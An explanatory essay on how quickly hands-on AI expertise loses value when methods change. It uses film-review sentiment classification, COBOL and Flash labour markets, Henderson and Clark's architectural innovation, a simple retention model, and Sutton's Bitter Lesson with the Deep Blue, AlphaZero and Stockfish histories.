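# How quickly hands-on AI expertise loses value when methods change

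## The methods AI has been built with

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things that take judgement when people do them, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s and have changed their approach more than once. For the first few decades, many of them tried to write down what human experts know. Later they had computers find patterns in examples, and since about 2020 much of the field has worked with a small number of very large programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text. With each method, builders (people who design, train or debug AI systems for a living) have learned much of what they know by doing the work, such as which settings to try first or what a particular kind of failure usually means. Some of this hands-on expertise is useful only with the method on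 which the builder learned it.

The methods can be compared on one small task, deciding whether a film review is favourable. Language researchers call this sentiment classification, and they call any program that sorts inputs into fixed classes a classifier. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) counts the task among the most enduring test beds in language processing. It is convenient because many reviewers also give a star rating, which can serve as the right answer. On an even mix of favourable and unfavourable reviews, random guessing scores about 50%.

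### Rules

In AI, a rule is an instruction that a person writes out in full, such as "if the text contains 'dreadful', subtract one from its score". To judge whether a text is positive or negative, a simple rule-based program counts the favourable and unfavourable words and picks whichever kind is more common.

In 2002 Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan's *Thumbs up?* tested hand-picked word lists on 1,400 film reviews from an internet newsgroup, half positive and half negative. The researchers asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that reveal a reviewer's opinion. A program using one student's ten words, which included "dazzling" and "unwatchable", classified 58% of the reviews correctly, and the other student's longer list got 64%. The main problem was ties, which the ten-word list produced on 75% of the reviews, mostly because none of its words appeared. The researchers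 then looked at word counts in the collection and drew up a list of fourteen items, which scored 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of unprompted, though reviewers do write things like "What was the director thinking?" The 69% is somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the items after looking at the same reviews they used to test the list.

These lists were made quickly, and a patient builder can do better. VADER, a rule-based tool that Gosai and colleagues describe, adds rules for punctuation, capital letters and words of degree to a vocabulary that people have checked by hand. But there are always more cases to cover. "Dark" may be praise in a review of a horror film, and "How could anyone sit through this movie?" is a complaint with no negative word in it. A rule-writer most needs domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the subject the system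 deals with, and the skill to keep hundreds of rules from conflicting.

### Features and a trained classifier

A builder can also choose only what to measure and let a calculation work out how much each measurement counts. A measured property of the input is called a feature. Pang and colleagues' features were the 16,165 words that occurred at least four times in their collection of 1,400 reviews. The calculation sets the weight of each feature using training data, which are examples that come with the right answer. The builder then checks the result on test data, examples kept out of the training, because a program that only stored its training reviews would score perfectly on them and be useless on anything else. Pang and colleagues split their reviews into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this so that each part was used once for testing.

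What comes out is a statistical model: a formula whose numbers come from data. The plainest one they tried, Naive Bayes, scores each class *c* for a review *d* as

P(*c* | *d*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(word₁ | *c*)^n₁ × P(word₂ | *c*)^n₂ × …

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the review. If "superb" is three times as frequent in favourable training reviews as in unfavourable ones, each "superb" triples the odds that a new review is favourable. The formula assumes that words occur independently of one another, which is plainly false ("special" makes "effects" likelier), and it works tolerably anyway. A support vector machine, another of their methods, treats each review as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

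The methods tested all scored between 80% and 83% at their best settings for single words. The choice among them mattered less than whether the features recorded how often each word occurred or only whether it occurred. The support vector machine scored 72.8% with word counts and 82.9% with presence alone, although earlier work on sorting texts by topic had suggested that counts worked better. Features that a linguist might have expected to help did little. Marking each word's part of speech made no consistent difference, and using the 2,633 adjectives in the collection gave worse results than using the 2,633 most common words of any kind.

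An expert at this stage needed a sense of what might matter in a review, enough statistics to choose and repair a model, and the patience to test hunches that mostly failed. Pang and colleagues knew that their features could not catch a reviewer who praises the plot and the cast at length and then writes that the film "can't hold up". They thought that solving this would require some analysis of how a text develops its argument.

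Feature builders still kept improving their results. In 2011 another group released a set of 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), half for training and half for testing. A classifier using runs of up to three words reached 91.87% accuracy on it, according to *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014). The reviews differ from those of 2002, so scores on the two sets are not strictly comparable.

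### A neural network trained on the raw text

A neural network is also a formula with adjustable numbers, but it has far more of them. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. The program makes guesses about a few reviews, measures the error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce it, and shifts them all slightly. It then repeats this with the next few reviews, thousands of times. The network gets the words in order, and useful features form in its middle layers without anyone supplying them.

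*Learning to Teach* (2018) uses a typical recipe. Each of the 10,000 most common words begins as a list of 256 random numbers. A recurrent network reads the review one word at a time, keeping a running summary, and a small classifier uses the final summary to predict whether the review is positive or negative. This scored about 88.5% on the IMDB reviews, which is worse than the older method from 2014 that used features built from runs of words. A network that starts from random numbers has to learn all its English from 25,000 reviews, and with so little data it tends to overfit, meaning it fits accidental features of its training examples.

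By this point, the builder's job was mostly knowing how to arrange the network's layers, how large to make them, how much to adjust the network at each training step, and when to stop training. Knowing about adjectives no longer helped much.

Pretraining dealt with the shortage of labelled examples. The builder first trains the network on a task with nearly unlimited data, usually predicting the next word of a text or a missing one, and then trains it briefly on the labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) reports error rates on IMDB for one family of recurrent networks: 13.5% from a random start, 10% with pretrained word representations, and 7.24% with the whole network pretrained. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), a network trained to generate reviews, without labels, contained a single unit whose value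 tracked whether the text was favourable. Setting one threshold on that unit classified reviews with 92.3% accuracy.

Also in 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into its running summary. In a transformer, each word's representation draws directly on those of other words in the passage, through a mechanism called attention that uses learned weights to set how much each contributes. The "it" in "it can't hold up" can draw on "film", two sentences earlier. The calculations for all the words can also run at the same time during training, which suits modern chips and made it practical to pretrain on far more text. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned three pretrained transformers on the IMDB reviews and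 got between 92.7% and 94.8%. One pass through the training reviews was enough and took less than nine minutes.

### An instruction to a large language model

A large language model is a very big transformer pretrained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* how a model can classify a review through prediction alone. To classify "I love this movie", a user adds a prompt, the text "Overall, it was a ___ movie", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "good" and "bad" in the gap. The more probable word is the classification.

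Today's models need fewer tricks because developers train them further after pretraining. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an output, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Reinforcement learning is much older than language models, and builders have long used it to train game-playing programs. In language models, it helps turn a program that continues text into one that follows instructions.

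Valdes Gonzalez used a two-sentence prompt that asks for the sentiment of the review and tells the model to respond "only with a single digit", 0 or 1. With no examples and no training on his part, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 96.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.5%. Adding two worked examples changed each score by less than a tenth of a point. Gosai and colleagues put large language models at 97–98% on the standard tests. The IMDB reviews have been public since 2011, so the pretraining text may well have included some of them, which could have raised the scores.

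Prompting a large model also does not always work better than fine-tuning, and it costs more. On single sentences from film reviews, GPT-4o scored 87.0% without examples, while the best fine-tuned transformer scored 94.5%. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that, at January 2026 prices, processing a million IMDB reviews would cost $843 to $1,175 with the large models and $12 to $33 with the fine-tuned ones.

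Almost anybody who can write clear English can write such a prompt, although people have developed techniques for doing it well. One prompt in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tells the model that it is "an expert sentiment analysis analyst", gives context, style and format under separate headings, and asks whether an earlier answer was correct, True or False. The deeper expertise now lies with the people who build the language model, who may never have thought about film reviews.

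### When each method prevailed

The dates below show when each method was the usual choice in language processing. Most of the methods were invented earlier. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, and the standard recurrent design to 1997. The later rows follow Liu and colleagues, who date one change to 2017–2019 and wrote in 2021 that another was under way. The boundary between rules and statistics is less exact.

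| Period | Usual method | What builders mostly worked on |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1980s | Hand-written rules | Writing down knowledge |
| 1990s to early 2010s | Statistical models | Features |
| Mid-2010s | Neural networks trained separately for each task | The arrangement of the network |
| From 2017–2019 | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | The training objective |
| From about 2021 | Pretraining, then prompting | The prompt |

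Among other fields, speech recognition turned to statistics earlier than this, and computer vision turned to neural networks quite suddenly after 2012. Computing power rose throughout. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 notable systems. That computation doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards, and a separate group of much larger models appeared from late 2015. They present these eras tentatively and say it is unclear when the middle one starts. On the whole, the methods that won were those that could use the extra computation, a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton made famous in a 2019 essay.

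The most recent change, to language models, was fast. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched 7,650 papers from the main language-processing conferences. The share that mentioned language models rose steadily from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% by the end of 2023, and the rise began well before ChatGPT came out. Mentioning language models is weak evidence of working on them, but a rise this large is hard to attribute to fashion alone.

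### Paradigms, strict and loose

Liu and colleagues call each of their stages a paradigm. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word this sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm was primarily an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a community of scientists accepts as a model of how to do research. Most scientists spend their careers on what he called normal science, solving the kinds of puzzles the paradigm defines. Sometimes failures that nobody can explain away accumulate, and a rival paradigm wins over the field. Kuhn claimed that such a revolution also changes which questions seem worth asking and what counts as a good answer, so the two sides partly misunderstand each other.

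Kuhn himself used the word "paradigm" loosely. Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who also ran an early machine translation research group, counted 21 senses of it in his book. In a 1969 postscript, he separated two main ones: everything the members of a scientific community share, and the concrete solved problems, or exemplars, on which students train. He thought that much scientific knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by working through exemplars and could not fully state it as rules. This is close to a description of hands-on expertise.

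AI researchers usually use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did, to mean roughly a way of building things. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI at Tesla, observed that sentiment classification could be done by writing code, training a neural network or prompting a language model. He called these software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* soon described them as three "software paradigms". It is doubtful that they meet Kuhn's standard, because the programs of 2002 and 2026 do the same job and their builders judge them the same way, by the share of unseen reviews they classify correctly. But part of Kuhn's idea does apply, because researchers in 2002 were still investigating whether adjectives matter more than other words, a question that someone writing a prompt has no reason to ask.

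An intermediate definition of "paradigm" is the most useful for tracking what happens to expertise. A paradigm is the set of methods, problems and standards that a field shares at a given time, and a paradigm shift is the replacement of one set by another. By this definition, the film-review task has gone through several paradigm shifts. Someone who learned in 2002 to record whether a word occurs in a review, and not how often, could gain ten percentage points of accuracy, but that knowledge can't be used in a prompt. Valdes Gonzalez's 2026 procedure still kept test reviews separate from training reviews, as that person would have done in 2002.

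## What it means for expertise to lose value

Expertise can lose value in several ways, and these can happen at different times. What someone building AI systems in 2002 knew about counting words in film reviews doesn't help a person write a prompt today, and in that sense it has lost its value. But an employer might have kept paying that builder well for years, and the builder's opinion about which method would succeed next might have been good or bad regardless.

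### Four kinds of value

Expertise can have several kinds of value. The simplest is usefulness for building the best system currently possible. Expertise is useful in this sense if that system would be worse, or would take longer to build, without someone who has the expertise. Market price is what employers pay for the skill, which depends on how many other people have it and how much old work still needs doing. Research use is how much a research community teaches the knowledge, publishes on it and starts new projects from it. Evidential worth is how much other people should change their minds when the expert makes a prediction, such as that a method is about to stop improving.

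People in a field can lose interest in a skill while it still works. In Valdes Gonzalez's 2026 comparison, a fine-tuned transformer beat GPT-4o on single sentences from film reviews, several years after much of the field had turned to prompting.

COBOL, a programming language for business records that dates from 1959, separates all four. Few people would choose it for a new system, so its usefulness at the frontier is close to nil. But old systems still run on it. Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* (2018) reports that the Bank of New York Mellon had 343 million lines in active use in 2012, and that the US Social Security Administration had about 60 million in 2014. Somebody has to maintain them. Dice's *COBOL Developers’ Last Great Task* (2022) counted 18,588 job postings in twelve months, with median pay of $92,421, even though the forecast it cited had openings falling by 11.5% over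 two years. In 2026, Payscale's *Average Senior COBOL Programmer Salary* (2026) gives $116,034. (The two figures cover different groups of programmers, so they don't show that pay rose.)

COBOL is little used in research. Most universities now concentrate on languages such as Python and Java, according to Business Today's *COBOL The 66 year old program that's running world’s biggest banks*. AI companies have brought about a small revival by using COBOL to test their models.

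How far to trust a COBOL programmer's opinion depends on the question, not on the programmer's salary. Someone who has maintained banks' core systems for thirty years is about the best person to ask whether a bank can replace its system by next spring, but has no special authority on which language programmers will favour in 2045.

### Why a price can hold while demand collapses

Adobe Flash was once a popular set of tools for making web games and advertisements. In April 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support it on the iPhone or iPad. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracked what happened next on a large online job market. Openings for Flash work fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, but hourly wages didn't fall, and the number of applicants per opening stayed roughly constant.

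The average hourly wage for Flash work held up because workers left as demand fell. Flash specialists began applying for different kinds of jobs while Flash openings were still fairly plentiful, and newcomers avoided the skill. Horton and Tambe compared the specialists with similar programmers on the same site who used other tools, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the result. Within the average, older workers seem to have taken lower wages and fewer hours, while younger ones gained modestly. Experience with Flash also carried over only partly to other work. The skill therefore lost much of its usefulness, which the hourly wage alone would not reveal.

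In the published version, Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude that workers avoid projects that use skills with a poor future unless the pay is much better, and that older workers mind less because they have fewer years left to use a new skill. They didn't study COBOL, but this pattern would help explain why COBOL programmers are scarce and fairly well paid.

### Displacement, forgetting, automation and saturation

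Displacement, where another method does the same job better without the skill, is only one reason expertise can lose value. The film-review builder's knowledge of word counts lost value this way. Flash is a less clear example of displacement than it looks, because Horton and Tambe report that people widely blame its decline on a business decision by Apple, not on a better technology.

Forgetting is close to the opposite, because the skill would still be useful but the people who had it have lost it, retired or died. Much of the trouble with COBOL comes from forgetting, and banks have responded by bringing back retired staff. Forgetting tends to raise pay for the people who still have the skill. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe predict that employers struggle to find the right skills when a technology is new, have little trouble once it is mature, and struggle again when it is obsolete and few people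 still know it.

With automation, a machine applies the same skill. An AI system needs knowledge of COBOL to read a COBOL program, write a specification of what it does and produce an equivalent in Java. IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition* describes firms working this way in 2026, though people still supervise the work. The knowledge is as useful as ever, but fewer people may need to have it.

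How far automation has replaced COBOL expertise is disputed, and most of those arguing have a commercial interest. IBM, whose mainframes run much of the code, responded to Anthropic's claims about its Claude models by pointing out that translation is only part of the job. BGR's *This Dying Programming Language Powers Global Infrastructure* reports that IBM's list of the other parts includes redesigning the data and keeping transactions intact. An Amazon Web Services executive whose product does such translations told ITPro, in *‘You need those experts to even define what these transformations are’*, that COBOL experts are still needed to check the output. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports large improvements in OpenAI's newest models on COBOL tests but considers preserving the business logic the harder problem. Automation seems to have taken over much of the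 translating but less of the checking.

Automation can also hurt wages and job prospects in a way that the decline of Flash did not. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that generative AI sharply reduced demand for labour on an online freelance market. Supply shrank less, so the remaining freelancers faced more competition. Perhaps Flash workers could find other work more easily because the rest of the software market was growing, whereas language models affect many skills at once.

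Saturation happens when nearly everybody has a skill. In machine learning, for example, every beginner learns to keep test data apart from training data, so the skill earns no one a premium. It is still necessary, because a builder who skipped this step would get worthless results.

### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit

A change in methods seldom makes everything an expert knows obsolete. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) is a well-known attempt in management research to work out which part becomes obsolete. It divides a firm's knowledge of its product in two. Component knowledge covers the idea behind each part and how to carry it out. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts work together. A maker of room fans, for example, has to understand motors and housings, and may also have learned that the best way to make a fan quieter is to work on how the motor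 and the housing affect each other.

An innovation can upset either kind of knowledge, or both, or neither, which gives four types:

| | Ideas behind the parts stay | Ideas behind the parts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts stay** | Incremental: a better fan blade | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one |
| **Links between parts change** | Architectural: a portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans | Radical: central air conditioning |

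Henderson and Clark say these distinctions are matters of degree. They focused on architectural innovation because it is hard to notice. Once an industry settles on a standard design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together. Their knowledge of the design turns into habits about which colleagues to talk to, which information to ignore and which fix to try first. Everyone can see that they need new skills if compressors and refrigerants replace the fan, but the old habits still seem to apply if the same motor and blade merely move into a small box on a table.

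They tested the idea on firms that made photolithographic aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. They collected development costs and sales for every project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic ideas behind the parts (a light source, a lens, an alignment system and a mechanism to hold everything in place) hardly changed in that time. But the way the parts worked together changed in four waves, and each time a new firm took the lead. Perkin-Elmer, for example, had 78% of sales in one generation of machine and 10% in the next, where GCA led with 55%. In the generation after that, GCA had 12% and Nikon had 70%.

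Henderson and Clark's most detailed example is Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner leaves a tiny gap between them, and the gap has to be exactly even. Kasper already had a mechanism for separating mask and wafer, but its precision barely mattered in a contact machine, so Kasper modified it slightly and sold the result as a proximity aligner. When customers complained, the firm blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had usually been the cause of problems with its older machines. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a Kasper team examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that manufacturing trouble and changes of management also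 played a part.

Perkin-Elmer's mistake shows how expertise can lose value as evidence. When its engineers compared their own machines with the newer type, called steppers, they correctly forecast the progress of the individual components, which they knew best. But they missed how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give the stepper a decisive advantage, so they were wrong about the outcome.

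The evidence covers four transitions in one industry, which Henderson and Clark chose partly because it offered several examples of the effect. Much of it comes from what participants remembered later. It is also about firms rather than individual engineers. An engineer at Kasper could have moved to Canon, keeping their useful knowledge of lenses and leaving Kasper's habits behind.

The scheme roughly fits the film-review builders. Replacing Naive Bayes with a support vector machine on the same features was a modular change, and going from hand-chosen features to a prompt was radical. The move from recurrent networks to transformers looks closest to architectural, because the units, weights and training method were familiar and the main change was in how the representations of different words connect. On that reading, someone who had spent years on recurrent networks could still use much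 of what they knew about training, but some of their feel for what a network could retain no longer applied.

### Change that helps the people already there

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson had drawn a simpler distinction between competence-enhancing changes, which build on what existing firms already know, and competence-destroying changes, which require new skills and make the old ones obsolete. Open University's *Knowledge and learning in the industry life cycle* explains that the first kind is expected to strengthen the leading firms and the second to let newcomers in. Henderson and Clark objected that an architectural change enhances and destroys competence at once, often in subtle ways.

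A later study of cancer drug research, *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, adds that how established firms fare depends not only on how much of their old competence is destroyed but also on whether they can acquire the new competence. The same seems true of individuals. The Flash developers who moved on quickly often had a good second skill, though their Flash knowledge lasted no longer than anyone else's.

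### An illustrative model of retention

A small formula helps in thinking about speed. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that a share *s* of an expert's useful knowledge is paradigm-specific, meaning useful only while the present paradigm lasts, and the rest is portable. Suppose also that paradigm shifts arrive at random, at an average rate of *h* a year. The chance that none has arrived after *T* years is e^(−hT). If none has, the expert still has everything, and otherwise the expert has 1 − *s*. Retention is the share of the knowledge that is still useful, and its expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

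e^(−hT) × 1 + (1 − e^(−hT)) × (1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − e^(−hT))

With *s* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.1, or an average of one shift a decade, expected retention is about 0.87 after two years and 0.56 after ten. Doubling the rate of shifts to *h* = 0.2 lowers expected retention to about 0.77 after two years and 0.39 after ten.

The 0.56 is an average of two outcomes. After ten years there is a 37% chance that no shift has come and the expert has lost nothing, and a 63% chance that the expert is down to 0.3. If the paradigm-specific part instead lost value steadily at the same rate, the average would follow the same curve, but every expert would be at 0.56 and would have seen the loss coming. With sudden shifts, an expert who has gone nine years without one is as likely to face one in the tenth year as in the first.

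The formula also assumes that the first shift takes the whole paradigm-specific share and later shifts take nothing more, which is generous. Other assumptions give similar results at first and very different ones later:

| Expected retention, with s = 0.7 and h = 0.1 | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first shift does damage | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Every shift takes 70% of what is left | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
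| All knowledge decays steadily, at a rate chosen to match the first row at 10 years | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Over a couple of years the choice hardly matters, and over a career it matters a great deal.

The model also assumes that the expert learns nothing new, so it overstates the losses of people who keep working, and it gives everyone the same *s*. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) presents an economic model that lets the loss differ between people. In it, experience builds both tacit knowledge that transfers to new technology and routines tied to the old one. Better technology raises the return on tacit knowledge but destroys some of the routines. Because people learn fastest early in their careers while their stock of routines keeps growing, better technology can make an extra year of experience more valuable for young workers and less valuable for veterans. This theoretical result depends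 on the assumed shapes of the curves, but it fits the older Flash workers' losses.

Retention here means only usefulness, not wages. Estimating it from the hourly wages of Flash developers would have given a figure close to 1 in the years when four-fifths of the job openings for them disappeared.

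## The bitter lesson and the arguments over it

The retention formula takes the rate of paradigm shifts as given and doesn't explain why they happen. The best-known explanation for AI comes from the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

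His reasoning has four steps:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Within one project the amount of computation is more or less fixed. Building in domain knowledge is then one of the few ways to get better results, so researchers do it.
3. After a while the built-in knowledge stops paying off and even gets in the way of further progress.
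4. Search (looking through many possibilities) and learning from data go on improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that search and learning work best in the long run, so researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress. If old knowledge merely stopped helping, a researcher could build it in now, enjoy the gain and delete it when faster computers arrived. Sutton expects worse because building in knowledge takes time away from methods that use more computation, people become committed to what they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. His evidence is four short histories: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

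### What Sutton says about researchers

He writes that the chess researchers whose methods lost in 1997 "were not good losers", and that trying to make systems work the way researchers thought their own minds worked was a colossal waste of time. He adds that researchers find it personally satisfying to build their knowledge into systems, and that the field, himself included, is still making the same kind of mistake.

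Sutton alleges that these researchers shared a bias towards methods that resemble human thinking. His evidence is his own reading of the four histories, and he had a stake in the argument because he works on learning methods himself. He doesn't say that the researchers were bad at their jobs or that their knowledge was false, and he writes that using it "always helps in the short term". TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) attributes to him the view that researchers indulge their vanity, but he never uses that word. He also doesn't follow anyone's career, so the essay doesn't show whether a researcher who backed the losing method could learn the winning one, or how good their next forecast was.

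### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search". A chess program searches by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line with an evaluation function and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip lines that cannot affect the choice. Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips and examined about 200 million positions a second.

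Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, explained why in a talk. His team's earlier machine, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level in tournaments, but in long matches human grandmasters learn a computer's weaknesses and "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". Hsu wrote in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that speed was therefore secondary in the new chip. The plan was to include every evaluation term found in chess books and add terms for every known weakness of computers. Hsu estimated that one chip did the work of 25 to 100 billion ordinary computer instructions a second to process 2.5 million positions. That is 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, which is a lot for a brute-force method.

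Deep Blue displaced chess expertise in searching less by imitating human judgement, but expertise in writing evaluation terms remained useful for two more decades.

Sutton reports that after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the researchers whose approach had lost said brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy. Papers at a workshop that year, listed in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), had titles such as "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", so some researchers did play the result down. But the objection about generality had some merit, because Deep Blue's combination of fast search and hand-written evaluation did not carry over to Go.

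### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Nobody managed to write down a good way to judge a position in the board game Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, attributes this to the game's subtlety and says the knowledge had to come from machine learning.

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent company, did this in stages. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned at first from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only by playing against itself. Late that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

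AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability and good forecasts and that it has seldom tried. How often the search visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*, which are usually better than *p* because they come from looking ahead. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and notes the result *z*. It then adjusts the network's weights, *θ*, to reduce

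(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights small. The improved network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Training started from random weights and used the same settings for all three games, apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years.

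The size of AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish depended on the match conditions. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of *D* points predicts a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%. AlphaZero scored 64% in the 2017 match, played at a fixed minute per move, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* gives each side's time as three hours a game. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports a score of 574.5 to 425.5, with Stockfish on powerful hardware and free to manage its own time. That is a lead of about 52 points, roughly half the 2017 lead.

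AlphaZero was the better player in both matches, though it examined far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues report 80,000 a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero used its computation mainly before the matches, to learn which moves to consider. Sutton's lesson is sometimes summed up as the victory of brute force, but that summary is wrong for this case.

### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. At the time of the AlphaZero matches, it evaluated positions with a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The film-review classifiers with features worked the same way. Stockfish kept relying on its hand-written evaluation for more than two years after losing the first match to AlphaZero, and the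 replacement came from shogi programmers.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network that runs fast on an ordinary processor, because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs and the program need not recalculate the rest. They kept the alpha-beta search and tested the network against the hand-written evaluation over 100,000 games.

| Date | Change | Measured effect, in Elo points |
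|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | Network added as an alternative to the hand-written evaluation | +93 in fast games, +89 in slower ones |
| August 2020 | Both combined: the network judges positions where the sides have similar material, the old code judges the rest | about +20 |
| 11 July 2023 | Hand-written evaluation removed | about −2 |
| 2024 | Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it | up to +27 for the whole release |

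The figure for the combination comes from the Chess Programming Wiki, which dates the removal to Stockfish 16, though Stockfish's own release notes date it to 16.1. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) gives the date of the removal.

The developers explained the removal in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. They had frozen the hand-written code when they introduced the network, hoping it would supply ideas for the network or the search, but this "did not materialize". They thought the code was probably the best of its kind, but it took up about a quarter of the program and now mattered only in positions that were nearly decided, where its speed made up for its errors. In three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting it weakened the program by an estimated 1.7 to 2.4 points. According to a copy of the project's wiki on Lichess, the old evaluation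 was by then about 250 points weaker than the network.

Writing evaluation terms went from essential to nearly useless for building the strongest program in just under three years. Research on it stopped sooner, with the freeze. Much of the developers' other expertise remained useful. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and the testing system that had tuned the old features now tests networks, playing tens of thousands of games to detect a difference of a few rating points.

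Although weaker, the old evaluation may also have been better for teaching, which the Elo figures don't measure. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* called the deletion a very bad idea, because the old evaluation's terms matched those in strategy books and a programmer could adapt them to a human player's level.

### Whether computation keeps getting cheaper

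The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which gives six reasons for thinking him wrong. The simplest dispute the first step of Sutton's argument. Brooks wrote that Moore's law, the steady growth in what a single chip can do, was slowing, and that some computer architects put the doubling time at twenty years, up from one. Training large networks already cost more than a university department could afford. Power was also a limit, since the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

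Brooks has so far been too pessimistic about the growth of computing power, because builders can use more chips when each chip stops improving. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' estimate that training compute doubled every six months supports this, though some of that growth came from higher spending. Sutton's argument assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper, and bigger budgets can't substitute for that forever. Brooks's complaint that only very rich companies could take part has held up better.

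The power objection is weaker than it looks, at least for games, because training a system and using it can require different amounts of power. AlphaZero needed four specialised chips to play, while Stockfish's network runs on an ordinary processor.

### Whether built-in knowledge gets in the way

Few people dispute that domain knowledge helps in the short term, but Sutton's claim that it always does is too strong. Some of the linguistic features tested in the 2002 film-review experiments did not improve the results.

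The claim that building human knowledge into a method holds it back later is harder to defend. Brooks's counterexample is the convolutional network, the type behind the image-recognition successes of the 2010s. It applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each position. People designed this feature into the network, and Brooks says that making a network learn it from examples would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude.

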